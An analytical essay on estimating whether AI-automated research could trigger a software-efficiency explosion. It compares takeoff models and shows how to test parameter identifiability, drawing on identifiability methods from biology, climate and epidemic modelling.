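With the tenfold rate, the estimate of 9% would already be above the threshold. But that rate does not fit the record if each unit of the logarithm adds 6.5 ECI points. Tenfold software progress would then add 15 points a year, which is all of the observed growth and would leave none to be explained by growth in training compute. A modeller who accepts the tenfold rate has to lower the 6.5 to about 3.9, which raises the threshold to 12%. The ECI trend is useful here because it rules out some combinations of values that seem reasonable separately.

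Chan and colleagues also write that gains from automation have not reached the threshold but are likely approaching it. They base this on an earlier version of the same paper, so it is not independent support. Todd looks at several indicators in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and reaches a similar view, that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress by much.

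### More tasks and more copies

Tadepalli asks whether progress would keep accelerating in the long run if recent trends continued. His model separates improvements in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from improvements in efficiency, the amount of work a given amount of compute yields on those tasks. Greater efficiency lets a company run a larger automated workforce on the same compute.

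Neither can replace the other. If AI became ever cheaper to run but could not take on new tasks, people would still have to do the rest and would hold up the whole. If AI took on new tasks but never became cheaper to run, a fixed stock of chips would support a fixed workforce, spread over more and more jobs. An explosion therefore requires two conditions:

efficiency returns = (growth of efficiency) / (growth of research effort) > 1

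capability returns = (rate at which the human-only share shrinks) / ((1 − σ) · growth of research effort) > 1

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is 0.61 in his central case. If people's share of the tasks halves, the maximum research output with unlimited AI labour doubles when σ is 0 and rises almost 6-fold when σ is 0.61.

He combines four estimates to get a logarithmic growth rate for efficiency of 0.92 a year, or 2.5-fold. Staff at leading AI companies grew by 0.86 a year, or 2.4-fold. The ratio of efficiency growth to staff growth is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

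Nobody has published a usable series for the human-only share, so he infers it from task lengths. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. He also assumes that research work has a Pareto tail across task lengths, so the share of work in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). He estimates k at 1.31 from METR's tasks, which means each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. He combines this with horizons that double every 131 days, attributes 46% of their growth to software, and gets capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

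In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion occurs in 49% of draws. Returns to efficiency exceed one in 56% of draws, and returns to capability do so in 85%. He says the 49% is only the share of draws from ranges he chose to span the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion. His more robust finding is that efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle, since its returns are the lower of the two in 80% of draws. Efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Explosions occur in none of the fifth of draws where it is slowest and in 85% of the fifth where it is fastest.

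This is consistent with the 9% and 15% that Cunningham and colleagues give. They estimate the strength of the feedback loop at today's level of automation, whereas Tadepalli calculates what it would become as the human-only share approaches zero. AI's help could be too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration now but become strong enough later.

The contrast with Kwa is sharper. His model and Tadepalli's use fairly similar assumptions about how fast AI has been taking over tasks, but opposite ones about how much this matters. Tadepalli's central values imply a slope equivalent to a 1/v of about 1.0, somewhat faster than Kwa's fast end. Yet with compute and staff fixed, no combination of values in Kwa's ranges produces an explosion. Acceleration in his model would require the labour exponent times v to exceed β, but the product is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3. Kwa attributes most past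 progress to compute, so automating labour has less effect in his model, while Tadepalli's model doesn't include experiment compute.

### How well the assumptions hold

Both calibrations divide growth rates, which gives the true returns only if research effort and efficiency have each been growing steadily. Tadepalli acknowledges that the periods in his data don't match. His staff growth figure covers the years since late 2022, his main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025, and another efficiency estimate goes back to 2012.

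A more serious problem is that he uses staff growth to measure growth in all research effort, on the grounds that AI supplied little of it. The efficiency returns are so close to 1 that this assumption has to be almost exactly right. If AI added 6% a year to research effort, they would fall to 1. If uplift rose from 1 to 1.6 over two years, as Kwa's anchor might suggest, they would be 0.84. Yet the calculation of capability returns assumes that AI rapidly took over research tasks in the same period. The method works best for years when AI did almost no research, which are also the least informative about automation.

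Dividing the growth rates too early could cause the opposite error, making returns look lower than they are. Staff numbers grew unusually fast after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and efficiency takes time to respond to a surge in effort.

The assumption of constant elasticities requires one value of k to describe tasks of every length. Tadepalli reports fits with different cut-offs, and they don't agree:

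| Tasks used in the fit | Number of tasks | k | Remaining work automated by each doubling of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer than 1 hour | 27 | 0.52 | 30% |
| Longer than 2 hours | 19 | 0.73 | 40% |
| Longer than 4 hours | 15 | 1.31 | 60% |

With a true Pareto tail, k would be about the same in every row. His central value is based on 15 tasks, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. METR has few measured times for long tasks, so the sample is missing very long ones, which makes the tail look thinner than it is and k too large. METR also designed these tasks to test AI rather than sampling them from the work of AI researchers, some of whose projects last for months.

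Capability returns stay above one when k is 0.52 and nothing else changes, but they fall to about 0.5 when σ is also 0, the lowest value in his range. Much of the gap between his central estimate of 3.45 and the median of his simulations, 2.01, arises because he draws k and σ from ranges that lie mostly below his central values.

The elasticities could also change as research proceeds. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI might produce a growth spurt instead of lasting acceleration. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI improves that stage until it needs no compute, training becomes only twice as efficient. Someone who measured the returns early in such a spurt would overestimate how long they would last.

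By comparison, assuming that the inputs are independent is fairly harmless. Tadepalli draws them separately because they come from unrelated sources, but some of the inputs are related. Fast software progress, for example, would raise both efficiency growth and software's share of the growth in time horizons. If the chances of meeting the two conditions stay at 56% and 85%, though, no relationship between the conditions could move the share of explosions outside 41% to 56%. His way of combining the efficiency estimates matters more. He averages the sources' own margins of error without adding anything for the disagreement between the sources. His 95% range for efficiency growth is 0.42 to 2.02, yet one of the four estimates he combines is 0.09. Accounting for the disagreement would make the range much wider, and efficiency growth is already the largest source of uncertainty.

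### Figures that companies could publish

Much of this uncertainty concerns facts that AI companies know or could find out. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is insufficient for forecasting automated AI research, and that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. Cunningham and colleagues have drawn up a list of what they would like companies to publish, with each item tied to a term in their condition:

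| Data requested | What it would help to determine |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024, including compute used after the main run | Growth of software efficiency |
| Efficiency gains measured at several scales | Whether better algorithms raise capability in the same way as more compute |
| Spending on staff, experiments and running AI researchers, and how fast each grows | Growth of research effort, and so r |
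| Staff numbers divided by seniority and by researchers and engineers | Growth of human labour |
| Total research spending, with a price index for what it buys | A separate check on the growth of research effort |
| Trials that give staff more and less capable AI | Rise in research effort per ECI point |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced, and AI's results on real training problems | AI's own contribution to research |
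| Interviews with staff about where AI is weak | Which tasks people will still have to do |

The division of spending matters because research effort grows at the average of its inputs' growth rates, weighted by their shares of the budget. Suppose staff and experiment compute each grow 3-fold in a year while the compute for running AI researchers grows 100-fold. If running AI researchers takes 1% of the budget, research effort grows 3.1-fold. If it takes 10%, effort grows 4.3-fold, and the same software progress implies that returns to research are about a fifth lower.

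Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, want governments to consider making such reporting compulsory. They argue that current rules either don't adequately cover AI that companies use internally for research or don't specify which indicators to report. They also ask for metrics that would reveal an acceleration as it begins, such as AI's share of research contributions and the pace of efficiency gains.

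A company could randomly assign its research teams to one of two AI systems with different capabilities for a few months and compare how much they get done. This would help estimate the term that Cunningham and colleagues know least about, and the trial need not be very precise if the systems are far enough apart. With systems four points apart, research effort would rise by 41% if their rough estimate is right and by 85% at the threshold. With a one-point difference, such as the one between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, the increases would be 9% and about 17%, which would be hard to tell apart.

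## How can one test what a fit has established?

Even if AI companies published all of these figures, a takeoff model might still fit them with many different parameter values. A close fit only shows that the model's equations can produce the historical record. Modellers need separate tests to find out whether it shows anything more, and they can run most of these before any new data arrive. Hydrologists, epidemiologists and climate scientists have used such tests for decades, because their models also tend to have more parameters than the data can determine.

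### Rescaling the equations

The easiest test can be done with pencil and paper. The modeller checks whether several parameters can be changed together while every simulated observation stays the same. If they can, those parameters are not structurally identifiable.

Some rescalings change only the units and leave every forecast the same. If a modeller counts research spending in cents instead of dollars, R becomes 100 times larger, and dividing δ by 100^λ restores the original growth rate.

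Multiplying λ and β by the same factor leaves a history of balanced growth unchanged but can change the forecast. In the earlier example, effort grows 2.5-fold and efficiency 3-fold a year, with λ at 0.96 and β at 0.80. If AI then takes over all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the model diverges after 5.7 years with these exponents and after 2.8 years with both doubled. The modeller therefore has to check how each rescaling affects the forecast as well as the fit to the past.

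### Recovering values the modeller already knows

Real records are never perfectly steady, so a rescaling that works only for steady growth doesn't show whether real data can determine the parameters. The next test uses simulated data. The modeller picks parameter values, generates an artificial history from them, adds errors as large as those in the real measurements, and fits the model as if the values were unknown. If the fit doesn't roughly recover the chosen values, nobody should trust the same procedure on real data.

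A profile likelihood shows which parameters the data do not determine. The modeller fixes one parameter at a trial value, refits all the others, records how well the model fits the data, and repeats this for many trial values. If the fit soon gets worse on both sides of the best value, the data determine the parameter. If the fit hardly changes, the data don't determine it, because changes in the other parameters can compensate.

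The table applies this to the law of motion. Each artificial record has eleven yearly measurements of software efficiency, generated with λ at 0.96 and β at 0.80. Effort grows 2.5-fold every year in the steady record, and 2.5-fold a year for seven years and then 4-fold a year for three in the other. For each trial value of λ, the fit can adjust β, δ and the starting level of efficiency. Misfit is the sum of the squared errors, each measured in units of the typical measurement error, and a rise of more than 3.84 rules out a value of λ at the usual 95% level.

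| λ fixed at | Best β, steady record | Rise in misfit, steady record | Best β, changing record | Rise in misfit, 10% errors | Rise in misfit, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.22 | 6.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.49 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.96 (true value) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.92 | 1.60 | 0 | 1.64 | 2.3 | 0.3 |

With the steady record, the profile is flat. Every value of λ fits perfectly if β is chosen to keep the ratio at 1.2. The change in effort helps only if the measurements are good. With errors of 10%, it rules out a λ of 0.30 but not 0.60 or 1.92. With errors of 30%, it rules out none of the values in the table. Real errors are probably larger than that, given how much published estimates of efficiency growth disagree, and the effort series has errors too.

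The data constrain the ratio r much better. In the changing record, it stays between about 1.2 and 1.35 while λ varies more than sixfold. But the estimate becomes unreliable when both exponents are very small. With λ at 0.03 and β at 0.05, r is only 0.6, but effort and difficulty have so little effect that efficiency growth only slows from about 3.5-fold to 2.6-fold a year over the decade. With 30% errors, that raises the misfit for the steady record by about 2, which isn't enough to exclude these values. A record of roughly steady growth therefore determines r only if the modeller has some reason to think that research effort matters a fair amount.

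### Reading the exponents off a time series

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) claims that none of this is much of an obstacle. It aims to test whether AI progress could run away, using series that operators already log, such as power use, bandwidth and benchmark scores. It describes the exponents in its model as "identifiable from observational series without simulation". It estimates the exponent on compute as a slope, the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when compute rises by 1% while capability, data, energy and policy stay fixed.

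These things did not stay fixed in the historical record, so a slope calculated from it need not equal λ, the effect of effort with efficiency held fixed. In the steady example, the pace of improvement, dS/dt, triples every year while effort grows 2.5-fold, so the slope of one against the other, in logarithms, is 1.2. This slope measures r, and it is 1.2 whether λ is 0.96 or 0.30.

Jafari and colleagues also propose a more direct test. They calculate p, the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when capability rises by 1%, and treat a value above 1 as a sign of a possible runaway. When software efficiency is used as the proxy for capability, any steady exponential growth gives a p of exactly 1, whatever drives it. The table compares this value with the true values in the example.

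| | λ = 0.96, β = 0.80 | λ = 0.30, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| p calculated from the historical series | 1 | 1 |
| True p with research effort held fixed | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| True p once AI does all the research, with compute fixed | 1.16 | 1.05 |

A statistical test on the historical series would find no evidence that p is above 1. Under the paper's rules, that result counts towards a certificate that progress cannot run away, even though progress would run away after full automation in both versions. The certificate also requires a limit on how fast capability can rise given the available power and bandwidth, and here all of the assurance would have to come from that limit.

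p also depends on the scale used to measure progress. The ECI has risen in a fairly straight line, so its pace is constant and p is about 0. The same progress measured in effective compute is exponential, which gives a p of 1. The paper claims that its elasticities don't change under any order-preserving rescaling of benchmark losses, but this example suggests otherwise.

The paper offers corrections for imperfect data, including tests for sudden changes in trend and the use of instruments, which are outside variables that help isolate the true signal in a noisy series. But it requires only that an instrument be unrelated to the measurement errors, and such an instrument can still rise along with all the other inputs. Jafari and colleagues leave to future work the methods for estimating the effect of a deliberate change. Their slopes would be correct in an experiment that varied one input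 at a time, but for historical series they are correct only where the inputs have moved separately by more than the measurement error.

### Forecasting with every set that fits

When many parameter sets fit, forecasting with just the best one makes little sense. The hydrologist Keith Beven helped develop GLUE (generalised likelihood uncertainty estimation) for this situation. The modeller runs the model over the past with thousands of parameter sets, discards those that miss the record by more than a chosen tolerance, and forecasts with all the others, giving more weight to those that fit better. History matching, which engineers have long used for oil reservoirs, also discards sets that fit too poorly, but in its simplest form it doesn't rank the ones that remain.

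Takeoff modellers often draw each parameter independently from a range they judge reasonable, as Tadepalli does. Some of the resulting combinations don't fit the historical record. Suppose a modeller thinks λ lies between 0.30 and 0.96 and β between 0.25 and 0.80. Each run in the table starts with efficiency growing 3-fold a year.

| Parameter set | Growth a year later, with people still doing the research | Time until the model diverges after full automation |
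|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.96, β = 0.80 | 3-fold | 5.7 years |
| λ = 0.30, β = 0.25 | 3-fold | 18 years |
| λ = 0.96, β = 0.25 | 6.3-fold | 15 months |
| λ = 0.30, β = 0.80 | 2.1-fold | Never |

The first two sets fit a history of steady tripling, but the last two do not, because they imply that growth would change drastically within a year even without any help from AI. Independent draws still include the last two, which produce the most extreme forecasts. If the modeller keeps only sets that fit, the model diverges after 6 to 18 years, whereas with independent draws it diverges anywhere from 15 months later to never. If the draws are uniform over the two ranges, about a third of them have an r below 1 and predict that progress slows, although r was 1.2 throughout the history.

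Modellers may reasonably distrust the record, since the measured ratio depends on how one counts research effort and whether one includes compute. A larger tolerance addresses this better than the wide, independent ranges some may prefer, because it keeps parameter sets with ratios on either side of 1.2 and discards only those too far off for any plausible error to explain.

### Loose parameters and tight predictions

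Biologists have shown that forecasting with all the parameter sets that fit the data can work well. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) examined 17 published models of processes inside living cells. One describes how a line of rat cells responds to growth factors. An earlier team had fitted its 48 parameters to only 68 data points from 14 experiments, and the 95% interval for every parameter still spanned more than a factor of 50. The model nevertheless gave tight predictions of how the cells would respond to new interventions, and later experiments confirmed some of these predictions.

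This is possible because a few combinations of parameters control nearly all of the model's behaviour. Gutenkunst and colleagues call these combinations stiff and the ones that barely matter sloppy. The data determine the stiff combinations, and the predictions depend on little else. All 17 models had this pattern, and in all but one, the range allowed for the sloppiest combination was generally more than a thousand times as wide as the range for the stiffest. More data of the same kind wouldn't have determined every parameter. When the researchers assumed an ideal record with 100 data points per parameter, each accurate to 10%, most of the models still had many parameters whose upper limit was more than double the lower one.

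Gutenkunst and colleagues then considered the opposite approach of measuring each parameter separately. They chose a prediction of how active a particular protein would be after a drug blocked one of the cell's signalling pathways. The prediction involves 24 of the 48 parameters. To predict the activity about as tightly as the joint fit did, an experimenter would have to measure all 24 to within 25%. For about 18 of the 24, knowing just that one parameter only to within a factor of 1,000 made the prediction useless, even though every parameter was then better known than after the joint fit.

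These results are a strong reason not to draw a takeoff model's parameters independently, since separate ranges lose the combinations that the data determine. In the law of motion, the ratio λ/β is a stiff combination, and the size of the two exponents is a sloppy one. A forecast that depends only on the ratio, such as how much a tenfold increase in effort would eventually yield, can be fairly tight even if neither exponent is well determined.

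The comparison fails for takeoff speed, which depends on the size of the exponents. The biologists' data came from 14 experiments that disturbed the cells in different ways, and the new interventions were similar to those disturbances. AI has had one history, with few disturbances, and full automation would be unlike anything in it. Gutenkunst and colleagues also set aside errors in the structure of the models, and they warn that a model can fit the data and predict successfully while being wrong in significant ways.

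### Climate models that match the past for different reasons

Climate scientists faced a similar problem when their models agreed with the past suspiciously well. Two uncertain quantities largely determine how much warming a climate model produces for the twentieth century. These are the total forcing, which is the extra energy that human activity traps, in watts per square metre, and the climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles. Greenhouse gases increase the forcing, and aerosols, tiny particles from pollution, reduce it by an uncertain amount.

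*Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity* (Kiehl, 2007) compared a wide range of climate models and found that their total forcing differed by a factor of two. Models with higher sensitivity tended to have lower forcing. Much of the difference in forcing came from aerosols, whose assumed effect varied threefold.

A simple energy balance shows how these differences can cancel. Knutti (2008), in *Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?*, puts past warming at 0.7°C and the heat flowing into the oceans at 0.7 watts per square metre. The warmer surface radiates the rest of the forcing back to space. A doubling of carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts, so the sensitivity has to be 1.6°C if the total forcing is 2.3 watts, and 4.3°C if it is only 1.3 watts. Both pairs produce the same warming so far, but the second implies much more warming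 later.

Knutti found a correlation of about −0.5 between forcing and sensitivity in a newer set of models. He thought it unlikely to be chance and suspected that modellers had made choices with the observed warming in mind. To measure the effect, he ran a simpler model many times and compared groups of runs with and without the correlation. A correlation of −0.5 narrowed the spread of simulated warming by about 20%. A correlation of −0.8 more than halved the spread in the twentieth and early twenty-first centuries, but had little effect by 2100, when greenhouse gases far outweigh aerosols.

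Critics had said that the close agreement gave a false sense of how well the models could predict. Knutti replied that correlated parameters are expected after fitting models to observations, and that they do no harm as long as nobody treats the agreement as an independent check. He still saw a danger in leaving out relevant effects, and most of the models omitted the effect of aerosols on clouds. If this effect reduced the forcing by another 0.5 watts per square metre, the models' average climate sensitivity would have to rise from 3.2°C to at least 5.2°C to match the same observations.

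Modellers differ in how far they go to match the record. In *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model*, Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020) report lowering their model's sensitivity, which had been around 7°C in an intermediate version, to match the observed warming. They say such a match can't count as a purely empirical result, because the modellers know the answer in advance. However, *Effective radiative forcing and adjustments in CMIP6 models* found no correlation between aerosol forcing and sensitivity in the latest generation of models, and little evidence that modelling groups in general were tuning either to reproduce past warming.

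In takeoff models, high returns to research with slow growth in effort can produce the same progress as low returns with fast growth in effort, just as sensitivity and forcing can trade off in climate models. But climate scientists have a well-tested energy balance, and they can compare their models with the pattern of warming across the globe as well as its average. Their forecasts also change less when the correlation between parameters is removed. Knutti found that removing it changed the long-term range only a little, whereas in the example above it turned a range of 6 to 18 years into one from 15 months to never. The sign and speed of a software acceleration depend on the difference between two exponents of similar size, so a modest error in either can change the answer completely.

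Climate scientists have also found a way to weaken the trade-off. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *New study determines Earth's climate sensitivity from recent global warming* describes how two researchers used only the warming since 1970, after which air-quality rules limited aerosol pollution. Because aerosol pollution changed less in this period, the warming constrains climate sensitivity more tightly. A takeoff modeller could look for a similar period, such as a few years in which a research group's staff hardly grew while its compute multiplied.

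### Predicting data that the fit has not used

The most familiar check is a hold-out test, in which the modeller fits the model to part of the data and compares its predictions with the rest. For a forecasting model, the held-out part should be the end of the series, because predicting a missing year between two known ones is too easy.

Such a test is only useful if the rival models predict different results for the held-out years. In the steady record, every pair of exponents with a ratio of 1.2 predicts continued tripling, so all of them pass. In the changing record, a modeller could fit the first seven years and predict the last three, using the actual growth in effort. Predicted efficiency then rises 89-fold with λ at 0.96 and 49-fold with λ at 0.30. Decent measurements could detect that difference if the first seven years gave the ratio exactly. Otherwise, a slightly lower β removes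 much of the difference, which is why the earlier table did not rule out the smaller exponent with 30% errors.

A real forecast is a stronger test than a hold-out, since the modeller can't have seen the answer. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, made one during the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain. They used a standard epidemic model, which tracks how people move from susceptible to infected to recovered or dead, and added a group of people in confinement. Two parameters describe how quickly people enter and leave confinement. If confinement is strong enough, infections peak and decline. Otherwise, their growth slows for a while and then becomes exponential again at a new rate. Growth slows at first in both cases, so a slowdown doesn't show that the epidemic is under control.

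Castro and colleagues fitted the model to active cases in Spain from 1 to 29 March 2020, with confinement starting on 11 March. The fit was good, but the parameter sets that agreed with the data gave conflicting forecasts. The epidemic peaked in 26% of them and kept growing in the other 74%. The actual peak came around 18 April. This doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because a 26% chance isn't negligible and because Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended. Castro and colleagues think the closure may have played an important role. If so, the conditions they had assumed no longer held, and we can't know how the forecast would have turned out under those conditions.

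Even a fit that included three weeks of data after the peak left about three months of uncertainty about when confirmed cases would fall below 1,000. In the simulated-data test described earlier, Castro and colleagues used a complete, error-free record of an outbreak that confinement failed to control. When they fitted only the growing phase, 3% of the forecasts still had confinement succeeding. They found that adding more data did not always narrow the forecasts.

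AI forecasting shares the main difficulty of epidemic forecasting. The effects of small differences in parameters grow exponentially, and the outcome depends on which side of a threshold the parameters fall. Automation also changes the system during the forecast period, as a lockdown does. But epidemiologists have watched many epidemics rise and fall, and they know that an outbreak must eventually run out of people to infect. They also get new figures every day and learn within weeks whether they were right. Nobody has observed an AI takeoff, and it is unclear where software efficiency would stop rising. An epidemiologist may mistake slower growth for a coming peak, while an AI forecaster, who is looking for acceleration, may mistake a temporary burst of progress for the start of an explosion.

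### Wrong inputs or wrong equations

A forecast can fail because the assumed inputs were wrong or because the model's parameters or equations were. Rerunning the old model with the actual inputs shows how much of the error came from each. Suppose a modeller expects effort to keep growing 2.5-fold a year and predicts that efficiency will rise 27-fold in three years. Effort in fact grows 4-fold a year, and efficiency rises 89-fold. If the modeller had used λ = 0.96, the rerun gives 89-fold, so the inputs explain the whole error. If the modeller had used λ = 0.30, the rerun gives 49-fold, so the inputs explain about half of the error, measured in logarithms, and the model's parameters or equations explain the rest.

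This distinction matters for takeoff because wrong inputs can be corrected with a new forecast of spending or hiring, but a model that is wrong about the response to effort would also misjudge what happens when AI multiplies that effort.

The Full Takeoff Model seems at first to have had the wrong inputs. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that with the settings Davidson chose, the model predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2040. That is five years earlier than the median in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which comes from many runs with varied parameters. Updating the model for faster growth in compute and algorithms moved the date up to the late 2020s or early 2030s without changing its basic design.

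But only part of that correction concerns inputs. Compute growth depends mainly on how much companies invest, whereas the model is supposed to calculate growth in software efficiency from the research that goes into it. If efficiency grew faster than expected because companies did more research than expected, the equations may be fine. If companies did about as much research as expected but got more out of it, the model's returns to research were too low, and so was its forecast of what automated researchers could achieve. Distinguishing these cases requires a record of research effort since 2023, which companies have not published.

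The model behind *AI 2027* made predictions that are easier to check. It predicted that the 80% time horizon would grow from 15 minutes in February 2025 to about 95 minutes a year later on the exponential curve, or 115 minutes on the superexponential one. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was little more than an hour. That is just over two doublings, compared with a predicted 2.7 to 2.9 even before counting any help from AI. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks and its curve fitting in between. Growth has since been faster, with the 50% horizon recently doubling about every 3.6 months, so the shortfall may have shrunk.

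We can't tell whether inputs or equations caused the shortfall, because the model extrapolated time horizon by calendar date and so had no inputs to correct afterwards. The AI Futures Model ties time horizon to effective compute, so a future miss should be easier to diagnose. If effective compute grows as that model assumed but time horizon does not, the link between them is wrong.

The forecasters' medians moved later in December 2025, mostly because of new equations, and earlier in April 2026, largely because of new measurements. Both shifts were more than a year, which shows how little the historical record had determined, though a stable median would not have proved the forecasts accurate.

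Judgement has sometimes done better than the model. Lifland says in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that the older model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, and that he moved his own median to 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. In December 2025 he thought the later date looked more accurate. He had guessed the direction of the error correctly, but nobody can grade either date until the milestone arrives.

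The same difficulty affects the longest record in the field. In 1988, Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain and predicted that AGI would arrive in 2010. In 1999, he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar methods to predict that it would arrive in the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project considers this a surprisingly good track record compared with what others were saying at the time. But Moravec's first date was wrong, and the other dates have not yet come.

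None of these comparisons tests how a model behaves once AI does most of the research. To prepare for that test, forecasters could publish not only a date but also a table of the research effort, software efficiency, uplift and time horizon that the model predicts for each year. Others could then replace the forecast inputs with the real ones and see which equation fails first.
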